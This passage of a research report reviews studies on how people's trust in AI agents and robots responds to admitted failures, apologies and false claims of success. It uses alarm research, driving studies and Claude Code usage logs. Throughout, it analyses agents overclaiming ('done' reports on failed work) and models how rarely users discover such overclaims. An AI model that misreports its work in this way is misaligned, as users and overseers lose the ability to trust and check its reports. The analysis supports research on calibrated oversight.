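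These results suggest that people start out trusting an AI advisor and lose trust only when they learn of its errors. In the experiments, the researchers revealed the errors because the AI abandoned its position in only 4% of conversations. When an agent admits its failures, users can adjust how much they rely on it without outside help.

Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell why the advisor was wrong. After four wrong answers, they gave similar ratings to the possibilities that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). A user who catches an agent overclaiming several times may be just as unsure whether it is careless or deceptive.

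### Repeated apologies and broken promises

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After the third mistake, none of these responses had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective.

Wadley's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* quotes Robert as concluding that the result supports the adage "three strikes and you're out", but that reading may be too harsh. Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* describes a related experiment in which a robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten tries. Someone who trusted this robot as much after three errors as before the first would be trusting it too much. The robot also had little chance to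 regain trust through good work, because only one box remained after the last error. Full restoration of trust is a poor goal for an unreliable machine, and falling short of it doesn't mean that people had given up on the robot.

In the related experiment, some participants heard the robot promise after each error, "I'll do better next time and get the right box." By the ninth box it had broken this promise twice, and it then repeated it. Participants' general attitude to working with robots made more difference to how well the promises worked than to how well the other responses worked. People who like the idea of a robot coworker may be more willing to believe that it will improve.

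In an online study by Nesset and colleagues, a robot's words and body language repeatedly failed to match. Trust was significantly lower when the robot made a promise and then broke it than when it gave a general apology.

An agent's admission can carry the same risk if it includes a promise to improve. Suppose an agent says, "I missed the billing file, and I'll check for locked files from now on." If it then misses another locked file, the user has both a second failure and a broken promise to hold against it. An agent that isn't sure it can improve would do better to admit only the failure, since that admission stays true however the next job goes.

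Later failures may reduce trust less than the first, at least when the robot breaks no promise. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Average trust dropped from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure and did not change significantly between the second and third failures. Trust started near the maximum, although participants had seen the robot complete only one puzzle and the researchers had warned them that it might make minor errors.

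The robot failed three times. Once it said nothing, once it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix it if necessary, and once it explained the failure and corrected it if it could. When it had put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more after either admission than after silence, and about as much after the vague admission as after the full one. When it had only frozen for 15 seconds, admitting this made no significant difference to trust.

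An agent that reported every brief delay as a failure might therefore gain nothing by it, and might even make users notice problems they would otherwise have ignored. These reports would also make it harder for users to find important admissions, such as the one about the billing file.

Whether the failures have one cause or many also seems to matter. After the second failure, people thought the robot less intelligent if it had failed in two different ways than if it had repeated the same mistake, although trust did not differ significantly. Admitting a new problem each time suggests that anything might go wrong, whereas several admissions about locked files point to one weakness.

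Every participant in this experiment saw the same robot give all three responses, so the experiment doesn't show how people would feel about a robot that admitted every failure or one that never admitted any.

### Early and late errors

The order of successes and failures can affect trust even when their number stays the same. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* with a simulated program that identified insects and spiders from photographs. Participants reviewed 40 photographs, and the program identified 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some people saw all the correct answers first, and others saw all the errors first. Participants rated their trust after every five photographs.

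The researchers analyzed results from 111 people. About half had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it. Trained people who saw the errors first had much lower trust on average, and it stayed low as the program improved. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had risen, while 11 said they had never trusted the program. One noticed the improvement but still thought the earlier mistakes "too scandalous". Trained people who saw the correct answers first began with high trust, but it fell when the errors came.

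The order made no significant difference for people without training. They trusted the program throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't recognize its mistakes and nobody pointed them out. Jones and colleagues found something similar when participants received no feedback.

Admitting early failures may therefore reduce inexperienced users' trust. If an agent fails on its first few jobs and hides it, a user who can't check the work may form a good first impression. If it admits the failures, the same user learns what an expert would have seen and may react as the trained participants did. The admission gives the user a more accurate picture of the agent, but the user might stop using it before it improves.

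Twenty-one errors in a row is an extreme start, and the program's overall accuracy was under 50%, so distrusting it was reasonable. The trained participants' mistake was not noticing, or not caring, that the program later became reliable. An agent's user could make the same mistake after an update fixes the cause of several admitted failures.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described *algorithm aversion*, the tendency of people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake to avoid it, even if it performs better than a human. One proposed explanation is the *perfect automation schema*, a belief that machines should work almost perfectly. People who believe this would find a machine's error more surprising than a person's and so lose more trust. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research that supports both parts of this explanation,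 finding that people often attribute near-perfect performance to algorithms and lose trust in them more quickly after errors, however serious the errors are.

If users expected agents to be perfect, admitting failures would be especially damaging to trust. But more recent evidence is mixed.

Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, found that trust fell more sharply after a human's mistake than after a robot's, the opposite of what Guo expected. Participants built structures from blocks, following instructions from either a human or a humanlike robot. The teammate gave wrong instructions in one round, then apologized, explained the mistake and promised to do better. By the end, trust in the robot had returned to its starting level, but trust in the human had not.

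The participants had trusted the robot less from the beginning, so its mistake may have surprised them less. They also remained less willing to rely on the robot than on the human, and this gap widened again in the final round. The study was a master's thesis, and Guo had difficulty finding 40 participants, so the results need to be replicated.

An experiment by Jones and colleagues points the other way. They compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants, and told people the right answer after every conversation. Here is how often people adopted the advisor's answer when the two disagreed:

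| | GPT-5 | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|
| In the first conversation | 83% | 50% |
| In the last, if the advisor had always been right | 90% | 51% |
| In the last, if it had been right half the time | 55% | 45% |

A record of errors lowered reliance on GPT-5 by 35 percentage points compared with a perfect record, but lowered reliance on human advisors by only 6. The flawed AI still persuaded slightly more people than the flawed human, so the larger drop doesn't mean people were avoiding the AI, as they would in algorithm aversion. People started with much more confidence in the AI's advice, and the errors removed most of that advantage.

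The researchers didn't tell participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. The human advisors explained even correct answers less convincingly than GPT-5 did, which may be why a good record helped them so little.

Both results make sense if the loss of trust depends on what people expected. Guo's participants expected less of the robot and lost less trust in it, while Jones and colleagues' participants relied heavily on the AI at first and had more trust to lose. Anthis and colleagues showed people one to five failures out of ten and found no sudden drop in trust. An experienced user who expects an agent to fail sometimes should therefore be less disturbed by an admission of failure than a new user who expects it to work every time.

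### Does a stream of admissions keep trust up?

The control group in the betting game provides the best evidence that trust can grow despite frequent failures if the system's confidence helps people tell which answers are wrong. Their system was wrong on about 18 of the 60 questions, but it always showed low confidence when it was wrong. People's bets rose early on, and they became better at judging the answers.

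Low confidence is not quite an admission of failure, and participants lost nothing when the system was wrong, because they could earn as much by betting that an answer was wrong as by betting that it was right. An agent's user can't profit from a missing file. The bets therefore measure trust in the system's signals more than trust in its ability to do the work, and repeated admissions of failure should affect the two differently.

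The counting model from earlier in this report makes the difference clear. If the user starts with the same estimates of skill and candor as before (80% each), five failures in a row change them as follows:

| What happened in the five failures | Expected success rate | Expected candor rate | Expected share of false "done" reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent admitted them all | 53% | 90% | 8% |
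| The user discovered five overclaims | 53% | 40% | 34% |

With the costs assumed earlier, the user can still accept a "done" report unchecked after five admitted failures, but should check every report after five false claims of success.

Candid admissions of failure are evidence that an agent is bad at a kind of work, and a user who receives many of them has good reason to stop giving it that work. But they can preserve the user's trust in the agent's reports, including its reports of success. That trust is most useful when the agent succeeds often enough for the user to keep using it. If the agent fails at half its tasks, the user may prefer to do the work without it, even if they believe everything it reports.

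## Whether admitted failures help users rely on AI at the right times

Trusting an agent's reports helps users only if it leads them to use the finished work and check the rest. Most experiments on trust measure its overall level, which can change while people keep accepting work they should reject. Researchers who study alarms have long worked on a similar problem, because operators also have to decide when to check.

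### A failure report as an alarm

An agent's failure report is like an alarm. An overclaim is a miss, where no alarm sounds though something is wrong, and an underclaim (reporting failure after succeeding) is a false alarm. The candor rate is then what alarm researchers call the *hit rate*, the share of real problems that set off the alarm.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is taking no precautions while it is silent. An AI agent's user complies by opening the billing file after the agent reports failing to update it, and relies on the agent by accepting a "done" report without checking.

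Ideally, false alarms would make people doubt an alarm only when it sounds, and misses would make them doubt it only when it is silent. But in Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, and they kept responding to invalid ones throughout.

### Why false alarms can do more damage

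Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are separate. In their experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. Some students had no help, and others had an automated aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers told those with an aid which kind of error to expect.

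| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults that set off the alarm | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Seconds to respond to a fault after a true alarm | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Skill at telling faults from safe readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

(The response time in the "no aid" column comes from the matching trials without an alarm.)

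Misses affected only students' reliance on the aid while the alarm was silent. Students whose aid often missed faults kept looking at the gauge, but they responded to alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid. False alarms affected both reliance and the response to alarms. Students whose aid often gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent, although they could safely have ignored the gauge then because their aid never missed a fault.

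Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, and often annoying, so people may come to see the aid as generally prone to error. An agent's underclaims could have the same effect. A user who opens a file that supposedly needs fixing and finds it finished will notice the underclaim at once, but may never notice an overclaim. Mittal and colleagues' participants rated an underclaim as mild, but they judged only a single case, and repeated underclaims could be much worse.

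The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and in the worst condition, four out of five safe trials produced a false alarm. A false "done" report might also look like a lie, unlike a missed alarm. So the finding that false alarms do more damage than missed alarms may not hold when users discover that an agent has overclaimed.

Trust ratings may also reflect false alarms and misses differently. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that trust explains why false alarms reduce compliance but not why misses reduce reliance. If that is right, users could start checking an agent's "done" reports after a false claim of success without much change in their trust ratings.

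### How readily an agent should admit failure

An agent is often unsure whether it has succeeded, so it needs some threshold for reporting a failure. A lower threshold catches more failures but also produces more underclaims. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and succeeds at 80. Here is how its reports might turn out at two thresholds, with the same underlying ability to detect its own failures:

| | Reports failure when fairly sure | Reports failure when in any doubt |
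|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (share of failures it admits) | 75% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate (share of successes it reports as failures) | 5% | 25% |
| Admitted failures | 15 | 19 |
| Underclaims | 4 | 20 |
| Overclaims | 5 | 1 |
| Accurate "done" reports | 76 | 60 |
| Chance that a failure report is true | 79% | 49% |
| Chance that "done" is true | 94% | 98% |

As assumed earlier, checking a job takes 5 minutes and an unnoticed failure wastes 60. A user who checks every failure report and accepts every "done" report loses 395 minutes at the first threshold (95 on checks and 300 on five unnoticed failures), but only 255 at the second. The agent that reports failure more readily is therefore better.

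But this assumes that false alarms don't affect reliance. If 20 underclaims make the user nervous enough to check the "done" reports too, the user spends 500 minutes checking all 100 jobs. Students in Dixon and colleagues' study reacted similarly when they kept watching a gauge they could have ignored. The agent that admits more of its failures then takes more of the user's time than the one that admits fewer.

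Reporting every doubt becomes less useful as the agent becomes more skilled. If it succeeded at 980 of 1,000 tasks with the same hit and false-alarm rates, it would correctly admit 19 failures and wrongly report failure on 245 tasks it had completed. Only 7% of its failure reports would be true, and with these costs the user would do best to ignore them. A more skilled agent needs either better ways to detect its failures or a higher threshold for reporting them.

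### Explanations that raise trust too far

Even an accurate statement about a system's errors can lead people to rely on it too much. In three studies, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003, *The role of trust in automation reliance*) had students judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

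The explanation corrected undertrust with a reliable aid, but could produce overtrust when the aid was unreliable. Suppose one agent updates files correctly 95% of the time and another 60% of the time, and a user who has seen one error from each expects both to succeed 75% of the time. If an apology raises both expectations to 90%, the user's estimate goes from 20 points too low to 5 points too low for the first agent, and from 15 points too high to 30 points too high for the second.

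An apology or explanation that doesn't make the system more reliable brings trust closer to the system's actual reliability only if the user trusted it too little beforehand, so restored trust isn't always a success. Trust-repair experiments usually measure how much trust returned without assessing how much was warranted. A company that tested several apologies and kept the one that restored the most trust might be choosing the one that best distracted users from a real weakness.

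*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people which facts had mattered to an AI's predictions did not reliably increase their trust in it. The 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing the AI's. These explanations described how the AI reached an answer, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues explained why a system might get one wrong.

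In Ahn and colleagues' study, telling participants the actual outcome after each prediction about a couple increased their trust in the AI but hardly improved their predictions. Some participants adjusted their guesses past the AI's prediction, and others moved away from it. Moving away was common after someone had followed the AI and learned that their own first guess had been better. They were applying a lesson from one couple to the next, although the AI's error about the first may have had no bearing on the second.

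### Telling the user which item to check

An agent can admit a particular failure without changing how much users trust it overall. If it reports "I updated 14 files; the billing file is unchanged", the user has a reason to distrust the billing file and, if the agent is usually candid, to accept the other 14. An apology without such information can only change the user's general attitude toward the agent. The objection to trust repair therefore applies much less to the admission than to the regret, excuses and promises that may come with it.

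A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears with every success as well as every failure, so as a warning it has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. If an agent fails at 20 of 100 tasks, the chance that it failed at any given task is 20% whether or not the user has read the disclaimer. A user who takes the disclaimer seriously has to open all 15 files, while one who reads the specific admission can go straight to the billing file.

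Research on chatbots broadly supports this distinction. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice and act on false AI answers, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, Kıyak and colleagues found that warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its advice on diagnoses.

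More specific information looks more promising, though there have been few studies. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail, which helped them catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. Such a description is more specific than a disclaimer, but it still covers a type of case, like an advance warning that an agent sometimes misses locked files. Blanchard and colleagues also mention evidence that telling people explicitly that an answer has no data behind it can change what they do. Such a statement is close to an agent's admission about a particular file, but Blanchard and colleagues think an organization's chatbot is unlikely to give one unprompted.

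Users also seem to prefer specific guidance. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people rated phrases like "AI can make mistakes" lower than direct advice to verify the results, and some wanted more detail on how to verify them. According to the study, people may also dislike seeing the same statement every time they use a tool.

A specific admission is useful only if the user can act on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which information about an AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about. Similarly, if an AI reports that a file is missing, a programmer can easily fix the problem, but someone who delegated the job because they can't program may be unable to finish it, even knowing which file is missing.

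### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

To find out whether a warning helps people choose which AI answers to accept, researchers have to measure acceptance of correct and incorrect answers separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) did this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty, while the others saw how uncertain it was about either the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word.

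| What the interface showed | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 31 points |
| Uncertainty about the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Uncertainty about each step | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Uncertainty about each word | 89% | 57% | 31 points |

None of the displays significantly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. The whole-answer display had the smallest difference between right and wrong answers, but this could be due to chance. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that AI models often underestimate their own uncertainty. The researchers deliberately kept such flaws, so participants may have had little useful information to act on.

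Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step also led people to check less. They opened the AI's links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that people judged the answer by the display instead of looking elsewhere. An agent's admission of failure could have a similar drawback. If the agent missed two files and names only one, the user may fix that file and trust the rest more than if the agent had said nothing.

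*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer, using an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. This gives some reason to worry that admitted failures won't help users judge when to rely on AI. Admitting a failure is different from disclosing an assumption, but both direct the user's attention to a few points, and the error may be somewhere else.

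*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found even less support for specific warnings. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT (the US law school admission test) and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a general disclaimer, some saw it with the words the model was least certain about highlighted, and some saw advice that implied an answer without stating one.

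These changes made people rely less on bad advice, but generally on good advice too. Only the general disclaimer made people better at choosing between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions. The highlights had the least effect of the three and lowered people's opinions of the advice.

This result counts against the idea that more specific warnings are always better, but highlighting a word is quite different from admitting a failure. A model's uncertainty about a word may be high because several synonyms would fit, even when its facts are right. Its uncertainty may also be low for every word in a faulty argument. An agent's report that a file is unchanged is a claim about the work itself, which the user can check by opening the file.

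Visible contradictions seem to help users more than highlights do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. A contradiction is evidence of a problem in that particular answer, and readers can see it without trusting the AI's estimate of its confidence.

Even a doubt unrelated to whether a particular answer is correct can help if it prompts people to check, as the random doubts in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. By contrast, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a finding that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Whether a vague warning helps probably depends on how easily people can check and how often the AI is wrong.

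### An adviser that sometimes declines to answer

An AI that gives no answer when it can't give a good one comes closer to admitting failure than one that expresses doubt. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received advice every time. In the other, the AI showed "No advice available" for two of the first six decisions. The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, for which everyone received advice:

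| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The two kinds of user responded significantly differently, although the drop among less confident users could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to reduced mental effort, since they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions. The comparison group's experience may also have contributed, because for two decisions its members were advised to choose the other of two equally good options, which they might have found pointless.

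The experts became more willing to accept advice, but these results don't show that they became better at judging it. The AI's recommendations were always sound, so nobody had a chance to reject a bad one. The researchers also told participants that the AI would advise them when its input was likely to help, but actually chose the abstentions at random. The experts therefore accepted more advice from a system that was no better at choosing when to give it. If some of the advice had been bad, they might have accepted more of that too, just as Dzindolet and colleagues' students relied more on aids that didn't warrant it.

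The experiment suggests that abstaining or admitting failure won't affect all users alike. A confident programmer may appreciate an agent that responds only when it has something to add, while a beginner may feel abandoned. A company that looked only at average acceptance could easily miss both effects.

### What would show better calibration

If candor only made people more suspicious, they would accept less of everything. Here are some invented figures for users of three agents that do equally good work:

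| The agent's failure reports | Users accept correct work | Users accept faulty work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% |
| Reports that only lower trust | 70% | 50% |
| Reports that improve calibration | 90% | 30% |

Both kinds of report reduce acceptance of faulty work, so a study that measured only over-reliance would count both as successes. The second row does not show a real success, because users' rejection of correct work rises by the same amount. A fair test also needs a group that receives the same number of failure reports, attached to jobs at random. If those users do equally well, the benefit came from general caution rather than the information in the reports.

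Even the third row could be misleading. Hardly anyone will accept a file that the agent says it didn't update, so admissions reduce acceptance of faulty work almost automatically. To find out whether users have learned how far to trust the agent, researchers would have to look at the jobs it reports as done. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time and never underclaim, but one admits all its failures and the other admits half. With the costs assumed earlier, users who have learned the difference should accept the first agent's "done" reports unchecked and check the second's. If they check both equally often, the first agent's admissions have helped them see which jobs to redo, but they haven't learned that its "done" reports are more reliable.

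## What single-session and longitudinal studies can show

Users need many tasks to learn how much to trust an agent's reports, but most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session. This affects the comparison between admitting failure and falsely claiming success, because users learn of an admitted failure immediately but may not discover a false claim for weeks.

### Four kinds of study

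| Design | Example | What researchers can learn about candor | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error in one sitting | The accountant's job interview | How people react just after an admission or an exposed falsehood | Whether the reaction lasts or changes after another failure |
| Many trials in one sitting | The betting game | How trust falls and recovers over a fixed run of errors | How often users would find the errors by themselves, or whether they would come back the next day |
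| Repeated sessions over days or weeks | Three drives with cruise control in six weeks | Whether an early advantage lasts | Much about rare events, if the study is small |
| Records of real use | Logs from a coding agent | What people do when the work is their own | Why they do it, or which reports were false unless someone checks |

A study with one error can miss effects that appear only after repeated errors. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment in which a robot tried to repair trust after each of three errors. The repairs significantly affected trust only after the second error.

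Running many trials in one session lets researchers follow trust from one error to the next, but people also get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. One of the requests contained a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. People who check less toward the end of a long experiment may be bored rather than more trusting.

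### Why short studies favor overclaims

Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks. One version admits every failure, while another always claims success, and users discover 10% of its overclaims. A user of the second version therefore discovers an overclaim on 2% of tasks. After n tasks, the share of users who have seen at least one admitted failure is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the share who have discovered at least one overclaim is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

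| Tasks | Honest agent: users who have seen an admitted failure | Overclaiming agent: users who have discovered an overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 87% |

Pochampally and colleagues gave 20 students five tasks in about 45 minutes. In a study of that size, about 13 students would see the honest agent admit a failure, but only about 2 would catch the other agent falsely claiming success. Such a study would record most of the annoyance that admissions cause but very little of the damage from false claims.

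Researchers can avoid this problem by revealing the overclaims themselves, but then far more users learn of one than would in ordinary use. After five tasks, 67% of users would know about an overclaim, seven times as many as would have discovered one on their own. In ordinary use, reaching 67% would take about 55 tasks. Such an experiment can measure how people react when they learn of an overclaim, but to say which agent users will trust more, researchers also need a separate estimate of how often users discover overclaims.

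The number of tasks matters less if each event does a fixed amount of harm to trust, because in this example there are ten admitted failures for every discovered overclaim whether users do 5 tasks or 100. A short study with enough participants could then measure both kinds of harm and compare them correctly.

But the harm probably isn't constant. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment, trust fell after the robot's first failure and then changed little, so later admissions may reduce trust less than the first. Someone who discovers an overclaim may check every later job, but a short study leaves almost no time to observe this. Users who discover an overclaim have an average of two tasks left in a five-task study, compared with 65 in a 100-task study. These averages assume that users discover each overclaim immediately, but a missing file might cause trouble only two weeks later, after a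 short study has ended.

The 87% also depends on all users being equally likely to notice overclaims. Suppose instead that half of them discover 20% of overclaims and the other half discover none. The share of users who have discovered at least one hardly changes after five tasks (9%), but after 100 tasks it is only 49%. A short study therefore can't show how many people will eventually find out, even if it measures the average discovery rate correctly.

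### Drivers who were warned and drivers who weren't

The best evidence that candor can help later comes from a study of drivers. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied the effects of giving people different descriptions of the same system.

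Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment, in which 51 people drove the same 56 km of highway in a simulator three times within six weeks. One group of 17 had read a correct description of the cruise control, another an idealized description that left out the system's problems, and the third an overcritical description that added problems that never occurred.

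| Description | Trust at the start | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | In between | Rose steadily |
| Idealized | Slightly higher | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Overcritical | Lower | Rose steadily |

In Beggiato and Krems's six-week study, the idealized description of the system damaged trust the most, although the system worked identically for everyone. If they had measured trust only at the start, that description would have looked best.

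The correct description also helped drivers pay attention at the right times. They had a second task on a screen, and those who knew the system's limits did less of it when a risky situation arose. Those given the idealized description learned to do this only after the system had failed in such a situation. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred soon stopped expecting them and were less alert by the second drive.

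A description of a car's limits warns drivers in advance, though, while an agent admits failure after it has done a job. The drivers also couldn't miss the failures, because everyone's route included them. The experiment therefore supports candor when people are certain to discover the failures, which is the case most favorable to candor. If only a tenth of the failures had been noticeable, the group given the idealized description might have stayed content for much longer.

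*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, followed drivers using adaptive cruise control on real roads. According to Beggiato's dissertation, 15 people who had read the owner's manual drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust rose quickly, leveled off after the fifth drive (about 3.5 hours in total), and didn't fall afterward. They tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered, so Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of them from time to time.

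Owning a system doesn't necessarily teach people what it can't do. AAA's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) describes a study of 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Researchers tested their understanding of the feature at the start and five more times over six months. The AAA Foundation's *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* reports that knowledge of the system's limits was often the weaker part of that understanding. Similarly, if an AI agent never admits its failures to a user, the user may work with it for months without learning which files it tends to miss.

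### Repeated sessions with AI

Few longitudinal studies of AI examine how it reports on its own work. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied the effects of personalizing a chatbot. Participants in every group rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, and they also felt closer to it. If researchers gave every participant a candid agent and saw a similar rise in trust, they couldn't attribute it to candor, because trust might have risen just as much with an agent that hid its failures.

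A single trust rating may also hide changes that partly cancel out. Over the three waves of surveys in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more reliable, but they also distinguished more between trust in its reliability, data safety and ethics. Someone who discovers an overclaim might similarly still think the agent writes good code but stop believing its summaries.

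The users with the longest experience were logistics experts interviewed for *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that these experts came to trust the system even though they recognized its imperfections, and that their trust seemed to depend on its transparency and consistency as well as its performance. This fits the idea that people can tolerate failures they know about. But the study had no comparison group using a less transparent system, and experts who had given up on the system or left the job would be hard to find years later.

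*Open Questions* also points out that measures of trust and reliance don't show whether people keep their own ability to reason. Someone who accepts an agent's work for a year may get worse at spotting its mistakes, and would then discover a smaller share of its overclaims while delegating more to it.

None of these studies compared an AI that admits its failures with one that hides them, and the small driving studies that varied the machine's reliability didn't either. In Kazi, Stanton and colleagues' *Designer Driving*, for example, 15 drivers used a simulated cruise control over ten days that was reliable all of the time, half of the time or never.

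### A theory of trust over time

De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) propose in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* that trust depends on *relationship equity*, the goodwill that grows or shrinks with how well two partners treat each other. They borrow the idea from research on couples, in which psychologists plotted a running total of positive minus negative behavior. A partner with a high total can commit an occasional breach without losing much trust, while one with a negative total may lose a lot over something small.

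They also distinguish trust repair from *trust dampening*, which lowers trust that is too high. A robot might dampen trust by warning that it could do badly, or by admitting to a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody noticed. Admitting a hidden failure is therefore a form of dampening, and it works if trust falls by the right amount. An experimenter who expected every good message to raise trust would wrongly conclude that the admission hadn't worked.

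De Visser and colleagues predict that dampening makes trust more resilient because people are prepared for errors. They add that a robot that keeps predicting failures that never happen may reduce trust over time. Drivers who read the overcritical description of cruise control trusted the system more with each drive, though. But they read it only at the beginning, whereas an agent could issue a groundless warning with every job.

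Suppose each job that seems successful adds one point to an agent's running total and each admitted failure subtracts one. After 100 tasks, the honest agent in the earlier example has 80 − 20 = 60 points. The overclaiming agent has 98 apparent successes and two discovered overclaims, so it falls behind only if each discovery subtracts more than 19 points. That is a heavy penalty, but perhaps a realistic one for something people see as a lie.

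But this total never revises old entries, and a user who discovers an overclaim has reason to doubt jobs they had already counted as successes. The theory implies that a long good record should make the discovery less damaging. A long record could instead make it more damaging, because the user has accepted more work that now needs checking. The counting model supports the first possibility, since one event changes an experienced user's estimates less, but Sobel's listener would give a proven liar no credit for past accuracy.

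De Visser and colleagues can't say which is right, because their paper sets out propositions for others to test and deliberately leaves open how to measure trust. But one of their propositions suggests a behavioral measure. They expect partners with little goodwill to rely on more formal rules, such as asking permission before each step, and coding agents already record how much permission their users require.

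### Records of real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users can approve each action or let the agent act without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time.

| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent never has to ask | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
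| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users seem both more and less trusting, depending on the measure. Anthropic thinks they have changed how they supervise the agent. A new user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, while an experienced user lets it run and steps in when something looks wrong. This could mean that experienced users' trust is well calibrated, but the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

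These figures also don't measure how users react to false reports. Users interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They usually discover an overclaim after the agent has finished, when it is too late to interrupt.

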